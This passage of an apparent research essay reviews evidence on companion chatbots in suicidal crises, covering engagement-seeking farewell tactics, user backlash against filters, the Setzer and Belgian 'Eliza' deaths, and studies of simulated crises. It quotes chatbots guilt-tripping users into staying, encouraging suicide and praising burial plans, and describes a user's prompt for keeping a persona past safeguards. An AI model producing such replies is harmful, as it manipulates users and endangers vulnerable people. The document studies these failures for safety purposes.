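| Farewell ignored | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

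Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The most effective, a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, drew almost 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the gain was about three messages and 82 seconds. The gain was similar in a third experiment with 1,160 people, whether they had chatted for 5 minutes or 15.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In the third experiment, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. In the main experiment, anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that their answers were short and irritated. In 250 of the continued conversations that the researchers read, 75.4% of users repeated that they were leaving and 42.8% answered politely, with some reassuring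 Jessie that she had been good company. The researchers measured curiosity and anger after the chat but did not vary them independently, so the role of these feelings is less certain than the effect of the replies.

The tactics differed in their effect on intent to quit. Restraint raised it from 46 to 74, and a claim to exist only for the user raised it to 70. Both also made people more likely to say they would warn others about the app and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The hint of something more to say had no significant effect on any of these measures, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations would learn to drop the restraint tactic and keep the hint. But participants only imagined using an app, and nobody observed whether real users cancelled.

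### Goodbyes and crisis referrals

A crisis referral also invites the user to leave the chat, at least long enough to make a call. If companion products learn to resist goodbyes, they might learn to avoid crisis referrals too. Chai's continuation rule would give a lower score to either a gracious goodbye or a helpline number if the user then stopped writing.

The comparison is only an analogy. The character tries to stop a user who says goodbye from leaving, whereas a user in crisis may want to stay and the character would have to suggest leaving. Curiosity and anger, which seem to have kept people from leaving Jessie, do little to explain why a suicidal person keeps writing. Farewells are also common enough for a model to learn a lot about them from ordinary conversations, while crises are rare. A character can also refer a user to help without ending the chat.

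The two situations can also overlap, and then the comparison no longer holds. Suppose Corin's captain writes, "Goodbye, Corin. You won't hear from me again." A simple goodbye would respect her wish to leave but could miss a suicide threat. "Wait, there is something I never told you about the voyage" would delay her without addressing the danger. "Before you go, are you thinking of killing yourself?" would also delay her, but suicide-prevention guidance recommends asking it. A count of messages sent after the farewell would rate both delays above the simple goodbye and would not distinguish the question about suicide from the tactic to keep her chatting.

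The study involved no users in distress. Researchers could extend it by sending the same characters an ordinary farewell, a crisis message and a farewell that implies suicide. If the characters that did the most to delay ordinary goodbyes also gave the fewest crisis referrals, the analogy would have some support.

### What a crisis can cost the company

A death connected to a product can cost its maker far more than a lost user, so a company that plans far enough ahead may want its characters to break role in a crisis. Let v be the future revenue that a referral puts at risk, S the cost to the company of a lawsuit and the bad press around it, and d the amount by which the referral lowers the chance of that cost. The referral pays for itself when

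d × S > v

At Character.AI's August 2026 rate of 44 cents a month, an average user who would have stayed two more years is worth $10.56 in revenue. If a lawsuit costs $5 million, an invented figure, referrals that drive these users away for good still make financial sense if they prevent one lawsuit per 470,000 users lost. For subscribers paying $9.99 a month, they would need to prevent about one per 21,000. False alarms weaken the case for referrals. If the company also loses 100 average users to mistaken referrals for every real crisis, referrals would need to prevent about one lawsuit per 4,700 real crises.

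Even so, breaking character is the better financial choice under a wide range of assumptions. A company may still not do it because its usual tests can't detect the benefit. An A/B test with 10,000 people over 30 days could show that referrals shorten chats, but it would almost never include a lawsuit. The costs of staying in character also come later and may fall on other people. Character.AI's founders returned to Google in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, two months before the first wrongful-death suit against Character.AI.

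The eventual costs seem to have been substantial. The company settled several families' lawsuits in early 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and its next chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed its financial trouble on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Finance.ua reports that it approached 28 possible financial partners and received one offer, which proved unworkable. Lawsuits were only part of the problem. Mint reports losses of $8 million to $9 million a month, which the court papers attribute to computing and staff, and computing alone cost more than the company earned.

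Legal pressure may have led Character.AI to interrupt its users more often, even though this could reduce engagement. On 22 October 2024, the day Sewell Setzer's mother sued, the company announced a pop-up that directs people to a suicide-prevention line when they type certain phrases, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. It may have planned both before the lawsuit.

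## Why users reject disclaimers and refusals as "filters"

Lawsuits give companies a reason to interrupt users more often, but many users resent these interruptions, which they call "the filter". Whether this resentment makes characters less safe in a crisis depends on which interruptions users object to.

### How users respond to a break

The easiest response to an unwanted reply is to replace it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts from Character.AI's official Reddit forum, where users describe swiping for a new answer, deleting messages and editing a character's words until they fit the story. Some believe that their edits train the character. On a product that trains as Chai did, every swipe would mark a reply as unwanted without recording why.

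Users can also leave a low rating or a bad review, sign a petition, cancel a subscription or move to a service with fewer restrictions, but it is hard to find out how many do. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* that tight restrictions may send people to less regulated platforms, but they infer this from users' frustration and did not follow anyone who left.

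Forums also make discontent look more common than it is. Suppose annoyed users are ten times as likely to post as contented ones, and x is the share of all users who are annoyed. Then

Share of posts that complain = 10x / (10x + 1 − x)

If only 9% of users were annoyed but they posted ten times as often as everyone else, about half of all posts would be complaints. The factor of ten is invented, but a company that read its forum instead of its retention figures could easily overestimate how much a safeguard hurts retention. In Chai's 2023 test, more users came back when the company added a moderation layer.

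### Replika in February 2023

The main historical case began in early February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, Replika's chatbots stopped taking part in erotic role-play.

Luka had sold romance as part of the product, offering Replika as a "partner" or "spouse" in its paid tiers. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* describes advertisements on Instagram and TikTok that promoted erotic role-play. Some users, however, had complained that their companions had become sexually aggressive. Kuyda, the chief executive, said that Replika was never meant to be an erotic partner. Company representatives said that 5% of conversations were explicit, but about 60% of paying users reportedly said that they had a romantic relationship with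 their chatbot. The change may therefore have affected much of what customers thought they were paying for, even if it affected only a small share of messages.

The new filters shut down sexual conversations and changed how the chatbots spoke. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, the researcher Rocha describes corporate-sounding scripts, some with a legal tone, that interrupted chats when a user typed certain words. People called their companions "lobotomized". Many felt abandoned or betrayed, according to 404 Media, and forum moderators posted crisis hotlines. Startup Daily describes a moderator's post that acknowledged users' grief, anxiety and despair and linked to Reddit's suicide-support forum. Another post, apparently from Replika's team, indicated that the old features would not return.

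Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a Denver man named Butterworth, who sometimes caught glimpses of his chatbot companion, Lily Rose, as she used to be, but then she would turn cold again. He found the isolation hardest because he did not know how to tell anyone he was grieving for a chatbot. On a forum he met a woman in California who had also lost hers, and the two began to role-play with each other by text.

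In late March Luka restored erotic role-play for users who had joined before February, but not for new users. It later launched a separate app, Blush, for romance. Restoring the feature only for those who had lost it is consistent with a response to customer anger, though Luka may have had other reasons.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used the update as a natural experiment and found that it led users to feel that their companion's identity had ended. That perception predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum member's summary of MIT Media Lab research on five companion communities, similarly reports that distress depended less on the technical change than on what users thought had happened. Many distinguished the companion from the company that hosted it, so they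 could believe that the companion still existed but the company had trapped or censored it.

This helps explain why users call these interruptions "filters". The word lets them blame the company rather than the character. If users in a crisis think the same way, they may discount a helpline number given in a corporate voice, because they don't see it as coming from the character they trust.

A crisis referral differs from the Replika change in that it takes a few lines, concerns the user's own safety, and the relationship can continue afterwards. The Replika episode is better evidence that an abrupt and lasting change in a companion's manner can itself cause distress, in this case serious enough that volunteers started handing out hotline numbers.

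### Complaints about Character.AI's filter

Two studies presented at the same conference in April 2026 examined what Character.AI's users say among themselves. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities. Three researchers built a list of codes from an initial sample, and two or three of them coded some posts together to settle the list. They did not calculate agreement between coders because they wanted to capture the range of experiences rather than count them.

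Some users complained that characters pushed innocent stories towards sex, which annoyed them, spoiled their immersion or, in a few cases, distressed them. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Users said the filter blocked scenes as mild as cuddling, and that replies stopped halfway through or just before a climax. They also found the filter inconsistent, since characters could still make degrading remarks about someone's gender or disability. Many blamed it for making characters duller. One user said a favourite character who had been adventurous was now passive and forgetful.

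The researchers also coded 2,468 character definitions, with high agreement (kappa = 0.82). Among the 1,468 most popular characters, 63% had definitions that set up an intimate relationship with the user. Any filter on romance would therefore interrupt much of what people came for.

Ma and colleagues studied a larger set of 22,374 highly ranked posts from October 2022 to March 2025. Three researchers coded 400 posts by hand to develop categories and checked the categories on another 200. They then had GPT-4o-mini label the full set. Agreement between the model and the researchers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect), was 0.76 for posts about communication but only 0.49 for posts about emotion. The researchers judged labels the model had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree.

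The most common expectation, found in 5,166 posts (23.1% of the total), was that a character should follow the story and remember who it was. Users complained about a character who did not recognise his own first name, and an interrogator who remained suspicious after a DNA test had cleared the suspect. Expectations about limits on content and privacy appeared in 2,355 posts (10.5%), including some from people who wanted tighter limits, such as a user trying to keep a story suitable for children. Ordinary mistakes by the model may therefore spoil immersion more often than the filter does. A company could try to please these users by improving its characters' memory without changing its safeguards.

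The complaints have different targets, and they differ in what they suggest about a crisis.

| What users object to | What they describe | What it suggests about a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked romance or sex | A reply stops partway through a love scene | Little, because nobody is in danger |
| False alarms on harmless fiction | A mild scene triggers a block | Users may learn to ignore warnings |
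| Changed personality | A lively character becomes passive or cold | Help in an unfamiliar voice may feel like a loss |
| Crisis notices | Very few recorded reactions | How users respond to the interruption that matters most is largely unknown |

A reward model trained on swipes may not keep these apart, and could score down referrals because users disliked interrupted love scenes.

### Reactions to crisis notices

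There is very little direct evidence on how users react to crisis notices. Neither forum study measured it, and most of the posts are too old to be much help. Character.AI announced its suicide-prevention pop-up in October 2024. Kieserman and colleagues collected posts between April and July 2025, but Reddit's research service withheld the most recent seven months, so their newest posts date from late 2024. Ma and colleagues covered 30 months, only about five of them after the announcement. Both sets of posts also predate Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for minors. A lack of complaints about the pop-up in these posts would not mean that users accept it.

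By late 2021, Replika was sending a suicide-hotline link to users who seemed suicidal, and it still did so in 2024, according to 404 Media. When the outlet searched Replika's forum for "suicide", it found screenshots in which the chatbot had mistaken a message about something else for a threat of self-harm. In other screenshots, it had encouraged suicide or responded to suicidal thoughts with arousal. People were therefore complaining about characters that failed to respond to danger as well as about false alarms, which suggests that users don't object only to interruptions.

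The same article discusses a Stanford survey of 1,006 student users of Replika, carried out in late 2021. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The hotline link evidently did not prevent these users from valuing the app. But the survey only included people who had used Replika for at least a month, so it would have missed anyone who received the link and left straight away, and it is unclear whether any of the thirty had been sent one. (The lead author also ran an educational AI company, and Luka has used the study in its publicity.)

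False alarms could turn users against crisis notices even if nobody minds them in a real crisis. Earlier studies found rates of 1 in 300 for severe vulnerability among Claude's users and 30.7% for dark role-play on Character.AI. If real crises and dark role-play occurred at those rates, 30,000 sessions would include 100 crises and 9,210 dark role-plays. A classifier that caught 90% of the crises and wrongly flagged 5% of the dark role-play would show 90 notices to people in danger and about 460 to people writing fiction. About 84% of the notices would be mistakes, and most users who saw one would know it only as an interruption to a story.

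### When a break feels like rejection

Users have a strong case against the way companies make chatbots break character. Most users know they are talking to software, so they learn nothing from a disclaimer. The company can also change a companion overnight after someone has spent months with it and paid for it.

The objection to filters is strongest for people who use characters to cope. One user described by Kieserman and colleagues acts out situations that once set off mental-health episodes, in a setting where nobody can get hurt, and considers this an important part of recovery. Ma and colleagues found emotional support and mental health among the motives in 2,387 posts (10.7%). One of these posts was by a person who was working through trauma with a chatbot while also seeing a therapist. People like these write frightening things on purpose, so a filter that reacts only to the words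 would interrupt conversations they find helpful.

There is also some experimental evidence that the fiction helps users. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which people discussed something stressful with a chatbot. Their stress fell more when the chatbot both validated their feelings and disclosed something about itself than when it did only one of these. A chatbot has no experiences to disclose, so this benefit came partly from something invented, and a disclaimer at that moment might have reduced it.

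An abrupt break can do the most damage just after a disclosure. Suppose Corin's captain tells him that she does not want to wake up tomorrow, which she has told nobody else. His reply begins to appear, then the app replaces it with "Message removed." She cannot tell whether the app objected to his words or to hers. She may conclude that she has said something unacceptable and should not say it again to anyone.

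Even a polite break can have this effect. The general-purpose model that Judd and colleagues tested almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the fictional clients to seek support. It also became more likely to acknowledge the risk as they disclosed more. But only 14% of its replies invited them to keep talking. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% (margin of error 0.1% to 3.5%) by the seventh turn. The model wasn't playing a character and no filter deleted anything, so this kind of withdrawal can come from the model itself.

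All of this supports breaking character more gently and leaving the conversation open, but it doesn't justify continuing the romance after someone says she wants to die, since that would also leave her disclosure unanswered.

### Whether reminders of non-humanity help

Some laws, including ones in New York and California, require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that these reminders may be ineffective and could even be harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* explains their reasoning.

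Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. This weakens the case for reminders, which assumes that people become attached because they forget. Knowing may even strengthen the bond. People confide in software because it will not judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Reminding an isolated person that their only source of support is not human could deepen their loneliness. In the most extreme case, a user told that a companion cannot be reached in this reality might think of leaving this reality to join the companion. A young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

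Other research supports the claim that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not prevent attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. The writers felt guilt, obligation, grief or distress even when they knew their companion was artificial. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls this "dual consciousness", in which people know that a chatbot cannot care about them but still feel connected to it.

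This evidence is skewed, though, because people who post about their attachment are the ones who became attached despite knowing the chatbot was software. Anyone who remembered that Corin was software, lost interest and closed the app would have had little reason to write about it. A reminder at two in the morning might also have effects, good or bad, that background knowledge does not.

There is less evidence for the warning about harm. It is plausible, but the final message shows only that the young person wished to join the chatbot, not that a reminder caused or strengthened the wish. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say the harm is possible, and Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

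Cases in which a user came to believe the fiction support the use of reminders. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) discusses Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent three weeks in 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Whenever he doubted it, the chatbot gave him another reason to continue. He broke free after consulting a different chatbot, Gemini, which told him that he had seen a language model produce a convincing but false story. Correction from outside the conversation clearly helped. But Brooks had known all along that ChatGPT was software, so a notice saying "I am not human" would not have changed his mistaken belief that its claims were true.

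Such a notice would be more useful to someone who believed a character's claim to be a real person. Kentucky's complaint alleges that some characters have tried to convince users of this. The notice probably does little for an attached user who already knows the character isn't a person, and it may hurt a lonely user who is confiding in the character. A reminder on a fixed timer appears to all of these users alike. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they want to know when an app should pause them. A trial could randomize the timing and wording and measure loneliness, time spent with other people and continued use.

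Their argument also applies only to reminders that the chatbot is not human, so it gives no reason to withhold a crisis line. An app can give the captain a number to call without also telling her then that Corin does not exist.

### Safewords and bleed in live role-play

People who role-play together have long needed both immersion and a way out. In live action role-play, or larp, players physically act out their characters, sometimes in frightening or romantic scenes. Feelings from the game can spill over into life outside it, which players call bleed. Roine and colleagues note that bleed can be pleasant when the feelings are good but confusing and harmful when they are not, and that keeping the game and outside life apart takes great self-control. Larp groups therefore agree beforehand on safewords that signal a real need to stop, and hold debriefings after the game.

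A safeword breaks character completely, yet players who want deep immersion accept it. They agreed to it before the game, they know what it means, and any of them can use it. The Replika scripts had none of these features. The company imposed them without warning, and users could not call for them or switch them off.

Some companion users already step outside the story. One person quoted by Ma and colleagues tells the character in mid-conversation to stop doing something, then deletes the instruction so that the story still reads smoothly. Models can sometimes follow such a switch. When the journalist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been declaring its love for him, to go back to search mode and help him buy a rake, it returned to a neutral tone. But it had ignored his earlier attempts to change the subject, and two of the three models in the RoleFUZZER tests often overrode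 a player's safety signals, so the reliability of a safeword depends on how well the model is trained to obey it.

Larp also has protections that a private chat lacks. Other people in the room may notice that a player is no longer acting, and the group can talk afterwards about what happened. Nobody else has shared a companion user's conversation. Roine and colleagues suggest that forums for people in AI relationships might serve as a kind of debrief, especially those whose rules state that companions are software. A forum could help someone like Butterworth, but would probably come too late for someone in immediate danger.

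The greater difficulty is that a safeword works only if the distressed player uses it, and someone who is suicidal may want the story to go on. The agreement would therefore also have to let the app interrupt. Before the first scene, the app could tell the captain that Corin will step out of the story if she seems to be in real danger, that he will ask her about it directly, and that she can resume the voyage afterwards. A company could test this by offering the agreement to half of its new users, showing both halves the same crisis notices, and comparing how many in each half dismissed the notice, called the number or stopped using the app.

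## What characters do when a user signals crisis

Two people who died by suicide had each first told a companion character about their suicidal thoughts, partly in the language of a story they shared with it. Their cases are the best-known evidence that a character can stay in role through a crisis. Researchers have since simulated such crises and studied logs of real ones, which makes it possible to compare the commercial explanation with the alternatives.

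### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died in February 2024. He was closest to the character Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*. The journalist Kevin Roose reported that Setzer knew she was not a real person.

He signaled crisis plainly in some messages and hinted at it in others, and the character's answers varied. In one published exchange, he wrote that he sometimes thought about killing himself. The character replied that she would not let him hurt himself or leave her, and that she would die if she lost him. This discouraged suicide, but in the voice of a possessive lover. His next message made death part of the romance by suggesting that they could die together.

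At another point the character asked Setzer directly whether he had been considering suicide and promised not to love him any less for his answer, according to lawsuit screenshots quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Suicide-prevention guidance recommends asking that question. But when Setzer said he was afraid of a painful death, the character told him not to talk that way and added, "That's not a good reason not to go through with it."

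Winter Is Coming's *Mother alleges AI chatbot based on Game of Thrones character drove son* quotes more of this exchange, in which the character was in tears and Setzer had described his fears in terms of a fantasy world's crimes and punishments. Her reply may be a garbled attempt to dissuade him, but someone deciding whether to live could easily read it as encouragement. Elsewhere she told him "don't even consider that!", according to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*.

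The teen's last messages did not mention death. According to the lawsuit, as quoted in The Nightly's *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen's suicide*, the character asked him to come home to her, he asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and she told him to do so. Anyone who knows about his suicide will understand "home" as death. A model continuing a love story had far less basis for that interpretation, unless its input still included his earlier messages about suicide.

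Little seems to have made the chatbot break character. Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, alleges that the system activated no meaningful safeguard when he expressed suicidal thoughts and repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide. The pop-up that now directs some users to a crisis line was added eight months after his death.

All of this comes from a complaint and press reports that quote it. The excerpts look like genuine chat logs, but lawyers for his mother, Megan Garcia, selected them, and they cover a small part of many months of conversation. The *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) opens by accusing AI developers of deliberately blurring fiction and reality to gain a foothold in the market. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the company had designed its chatbots to hook children by flattering them and encouraging long conversations.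 This is the strongest form of the incentive explanation, and it remains an allegation.

A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, saying she was not prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026, as did the families in four other cases. The terms were not immediately available, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the character's replies caused Setzer's death, or why the model produced them.

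### The Belgian man and Eliza

The other case involves Chai, where a Belgian researcher in his thirties, whom the press calls Pierre, talked with a character named Eliza for six weeks before his death in early 2023. He was intensely anxious about climate change. His widow said he no longer saw any human solution to it and had placed all his hopes in technology, according to an account of her interview in the AI Incident Database.

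Pierre offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, she replied that they would live together "as one person, in paradise", according to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023). Futurism's *Appalling Tragedy* reports that she also insisted he loved her more than his wife, and told him that his wife and children were dead.

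These details come from chat logs that Pierre's widow gave to the newspaper La Libre, so readers have only a journalist's account of the logs. Reports differ on who raised the idea of sacrifice. The Markup and Futurism say Pierre did, while *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* says Eliza did, and also quotes La Libre's finding that she "never contradicted" him. A tendency to agree with users could explain why a chatbot accepted such an offer, but it is a weaker explanation if the chatbot suggested it first.

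None of the quoted replies discourages suicide, whereas some of the replies to Setzer did. It is unclear whether the app displayed a warning, but it seems unlikely that it interrupted the conversation, since Chai described no procedure for a user in crisis in its June 2023 safety paper.

Pierre's case is easier than Setzer's to connect to a documented engagement incentive, because Chai published its method for selecting engaging replies in the same month that La Libre reported his story. But the line about paradise may not have depended on that incentive. Eliza ran on GPT-J, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*. GPT-J had no safety training, so it could have written the line before any reward model chose between candidate replies.

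Another Belgian newspaper, De Standaard, tried the same chatbot technology and concluded that it could encourage suicide, according to a forum post titled *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. Its journalists presumably had not talked to Eliza for six weeks first, so a long relationship was probably not necessary either.

### Why a shared story makes a crisis harder to read

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare conversations with chatbots to novels and games. A reader cannot change what happens in a novel, but a chatbot and its user decide together what is true in their story. They also argue that people can be moved by a character they know is invented.

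The argument helps explain both exchanges. If Setzer and his character had established that she was waiting for him somewhere else, "come home" was a natural line for her. If Pierre and Eliza had agreed that she could save humanity, his death could appear to have a purpose. In each case, the story already included a way of talking about death, so a reply that fitted the story could also sound like approval of suicide.

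### What inverse reinforcement learning can reveal

Two deaths are too few to establish how companion chatbots usually respond to distress. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns in about 47,000 turns of conversation with Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The study used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that starts with observed behaviour and works out which rewards would make it a sensible choice.

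The researchers sorted user messages into five states, including distress about outside events, inner distress and requests for help. They sorted replies into seven types, including advice, comfort, follow-up questions, and a combined category for boundaries, pushback and referrals. For each state s and reply type a, the method estimates a value Q(s, a), which takes account of what tends to happen next in the conversation. The inferred policy, meaning how likely the chatbot is to give each type of reply in each state, is

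P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over every reply type b

If asking a question has a value one unit higher than giving advice when a user is in distress, the chatbot is about 2.7 times as likely to ask a question as to give advice.

These values describe what the chatbot does, and different training goals can produce the same values. Suppose Corin usually answers his captain's distress with a question. One company might have trained him to do so because questions keep people chatting, and another because clinicians recommend it. A third might have written "curious" in his character definition. The method would infer a high reward for questions in all three cases. Chu and colleagues say the method cannot recover a platform's training objective, because the behaviour they observe also reflects the chatbot's instructions and safety layers.

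When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika asked follow-up questions 22 points more often than Character.AI. Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, probably because its figures combine 112 characters. The settings also differed, since users of Character.AI and Replika donated their own chats, while 110 study participants talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks.

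Chu and colleagues were especially interested in corrective friction, meaning follow-up questions and pushback that might interrupt a harmful line of thought. When users were in inner distress, GPT-4.1's follow-up questions fell by about 8 points a week. Its use of boundaries, pushback and referrals rose by about 4 points a week, but most of that increase came from limiting the conversation or sending the user elsewhere, and only 8% was pushback.

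This result gives little support to the incentive explanation. Only GPT-4.1 had several weeks of data, so the study can't show whether friction also declines on Character.AI or Replika. GPT-4.1 was not playing a character, and a model trained to keep people chatting would have no obvious reason to refer them elsewhere more often. An exploratory comparison of Replika users also points against that explanation. Users with more depression, anxiety and loneliness received more follow-up questions about inner distress, by 26 points, and less agreement with their beliefs.

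The researchers also excluded very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which reduced the Character.AI transcripts from 496 to 98. The study is therefore better evidence about people confiding in a companion than about people who, like Setzer, were acting out a story.

### 960 simulated crises

The most direct test of crisis replies is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026), an evaluation by researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and FAR.AI, a research organisation. They had a language model play six people aged 13 to 68, each in two versions, one with passive thoughts of suicide and one with a plan. Each version had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, for a total of 960 conversations.

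Four of the chatbots were companions: Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a bullying cheerleader and a therapist) that ran on the same model. The others were general-purpose assistants in their default mode. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour and seven protective ones, and judged whether the chatbot had fully recognised the risk.

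| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 44–58% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 44–58% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 44–58% |
| Replika | 76.7% | 44–58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 88.3% |

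(The recognition range covers all four companions. One reply could receive several flags.)

The companions averaged 15.1 harmful flags per conversation, against 5.0 for the assistants. When users had suicidal thoughts, the companions gave a crisis referral in 5.4% of conversations and the assistants in 82.9%. When users had a suicide plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%.

The companions' replies were still often sympathetic. In conversations about suicidal thoughts, they showed non-judgmental listening 60% as often as the assistants did. Some of their worst replies were gentle. When a simulated widow told Replika that she was about to act on her plan, it answered, "Rest when you're ready". The best-friend character, writing in the third person as a man named Marcus, praised the clothes she had chosen for her burial.

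Changing the character affected the kind of harm more than the amount. In conversations about suicidal thoughts, the bully averaged 4.6 flags for shaming the user and the best friend almost none. But once users had a plan, the friend averaged slightly more flags for harm than the bully, 21.2 against 19.7, so defining a character as kind did not protect users. All three characters used the same model, so the cause is probably something they shared, such as the model's training or the product's general instructions.

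In one conversation, a simulated father described a suicide plan to the best-friend character, and the product's content filter did not interrupt until turn 18. On the next turn, the character resumed narrating the plan despite the filter. The interruption briefly broke the fiction, but it gave the father no help and did not change how the character replied.

The exact rates are less certain than the broad difference between the systems. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but they did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and one of the safest systems in the test, which could have biased the results. Before the researchers revised their rubric, only four of the six experts agreed with the flag for replies that take the place of professional care. That flag accounts for about 30% of the companions' flags in conversations about a plan. The simulated users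 also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, including Singlish, which some models may understand better than others.

These doubts matter less for referrals, which are easy to identify, though the transcripts may have missed notices an app displayed outside the chat. Liao and colleagues describe companion products as optimised for engagement, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the failures come from instructions, training, product design or something else.

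### Role-play without engagement training

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie et al., June 2026) helps separate the effect of playing a role from the effect of a company's training. The researchers interviewed 16 users of role-play companions, then built their own companion site with characters based on 500 of the most popular ones on Character.AI. They ran the characters on GPT-4.1, using only written instructions to set each role, and did not train the model on role-play or reward it for keeping people on the site.

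In the first seven days of the 14-day study, 102 Australian adults chatted with the characters, producing 17,305 pairs of messages. An automatic moderation tool flagged 70 of these pairs, or 0.4%, for self-harm, and two researchers reviewed the flagged material. The characters generally stayed in role and did not refuse to discuss self-harm. In the printed example, a participant asked Walter White, the drug manufacturer from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and the character chose death.

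The participant in that exchange asked about a fictional man's choice and was not signaling a crisis, and the answer fits the character. Deng and colleagues were worried because the system could not reliably tell such a question from a real person's thoughts about dying. But they excluded people with serious mental-health conditions from their study, and they report too little about the other 69 pairs to show how the characters would answer someone in danger.

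It does show that a character can stay in role without an engagement reward when self-harm comes up. Chu and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-4.1, without a character, and it increasingly set boundaries and referred distressed users to outside help. The role may explain the difference, but the two groups of people were also talking about different things, which could explain it instead.

The characters refused some requests without leaving the role. Angel Dust, a character from an animated series, turned down a sexual request with a joke, and the participant's mood then fell from 5 to 3 on the study's emoji scale. Other refusals like this were sometimes followed by a drop in mood too. Even a refusal in character can disappoint a user, so a company that trains its characters on user approval could still teach them to refuse less.

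### Logs from 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. One had died by suicide while messaging. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, so the logs mostly concern a general-purpose assistant.

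A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories. Because suicidal messages were so sensitive, two researchers read all 81 that the model had flagged and confirmed 69. In the replies that followed, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings 66.2% of the time. It discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9% of cases, or about seven.

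These were explicit messages, so missed hints do not explain all the failures. The researchers checked only the messages that the model had flagged, not the hundreds of thousands it had passed over, so they may never have seen euphemisms such as "coming home." Moore and colleagues also deliberately chose an extreme sample, keeping only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the percentages can't be generalized to typical users.

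Most people in the logs were using an assistant, but many had turned it into something like a companion. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. One participant asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations. Users can therefore create a role and keep it from being interrupted, even on a product that was not designed for role-play.

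Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards against such talk may weaken as a chat gets longer, but they note that people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become romantic. They did not measure whether replies to suicidal messages got worse as chats got longer.

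### Four explanations compared

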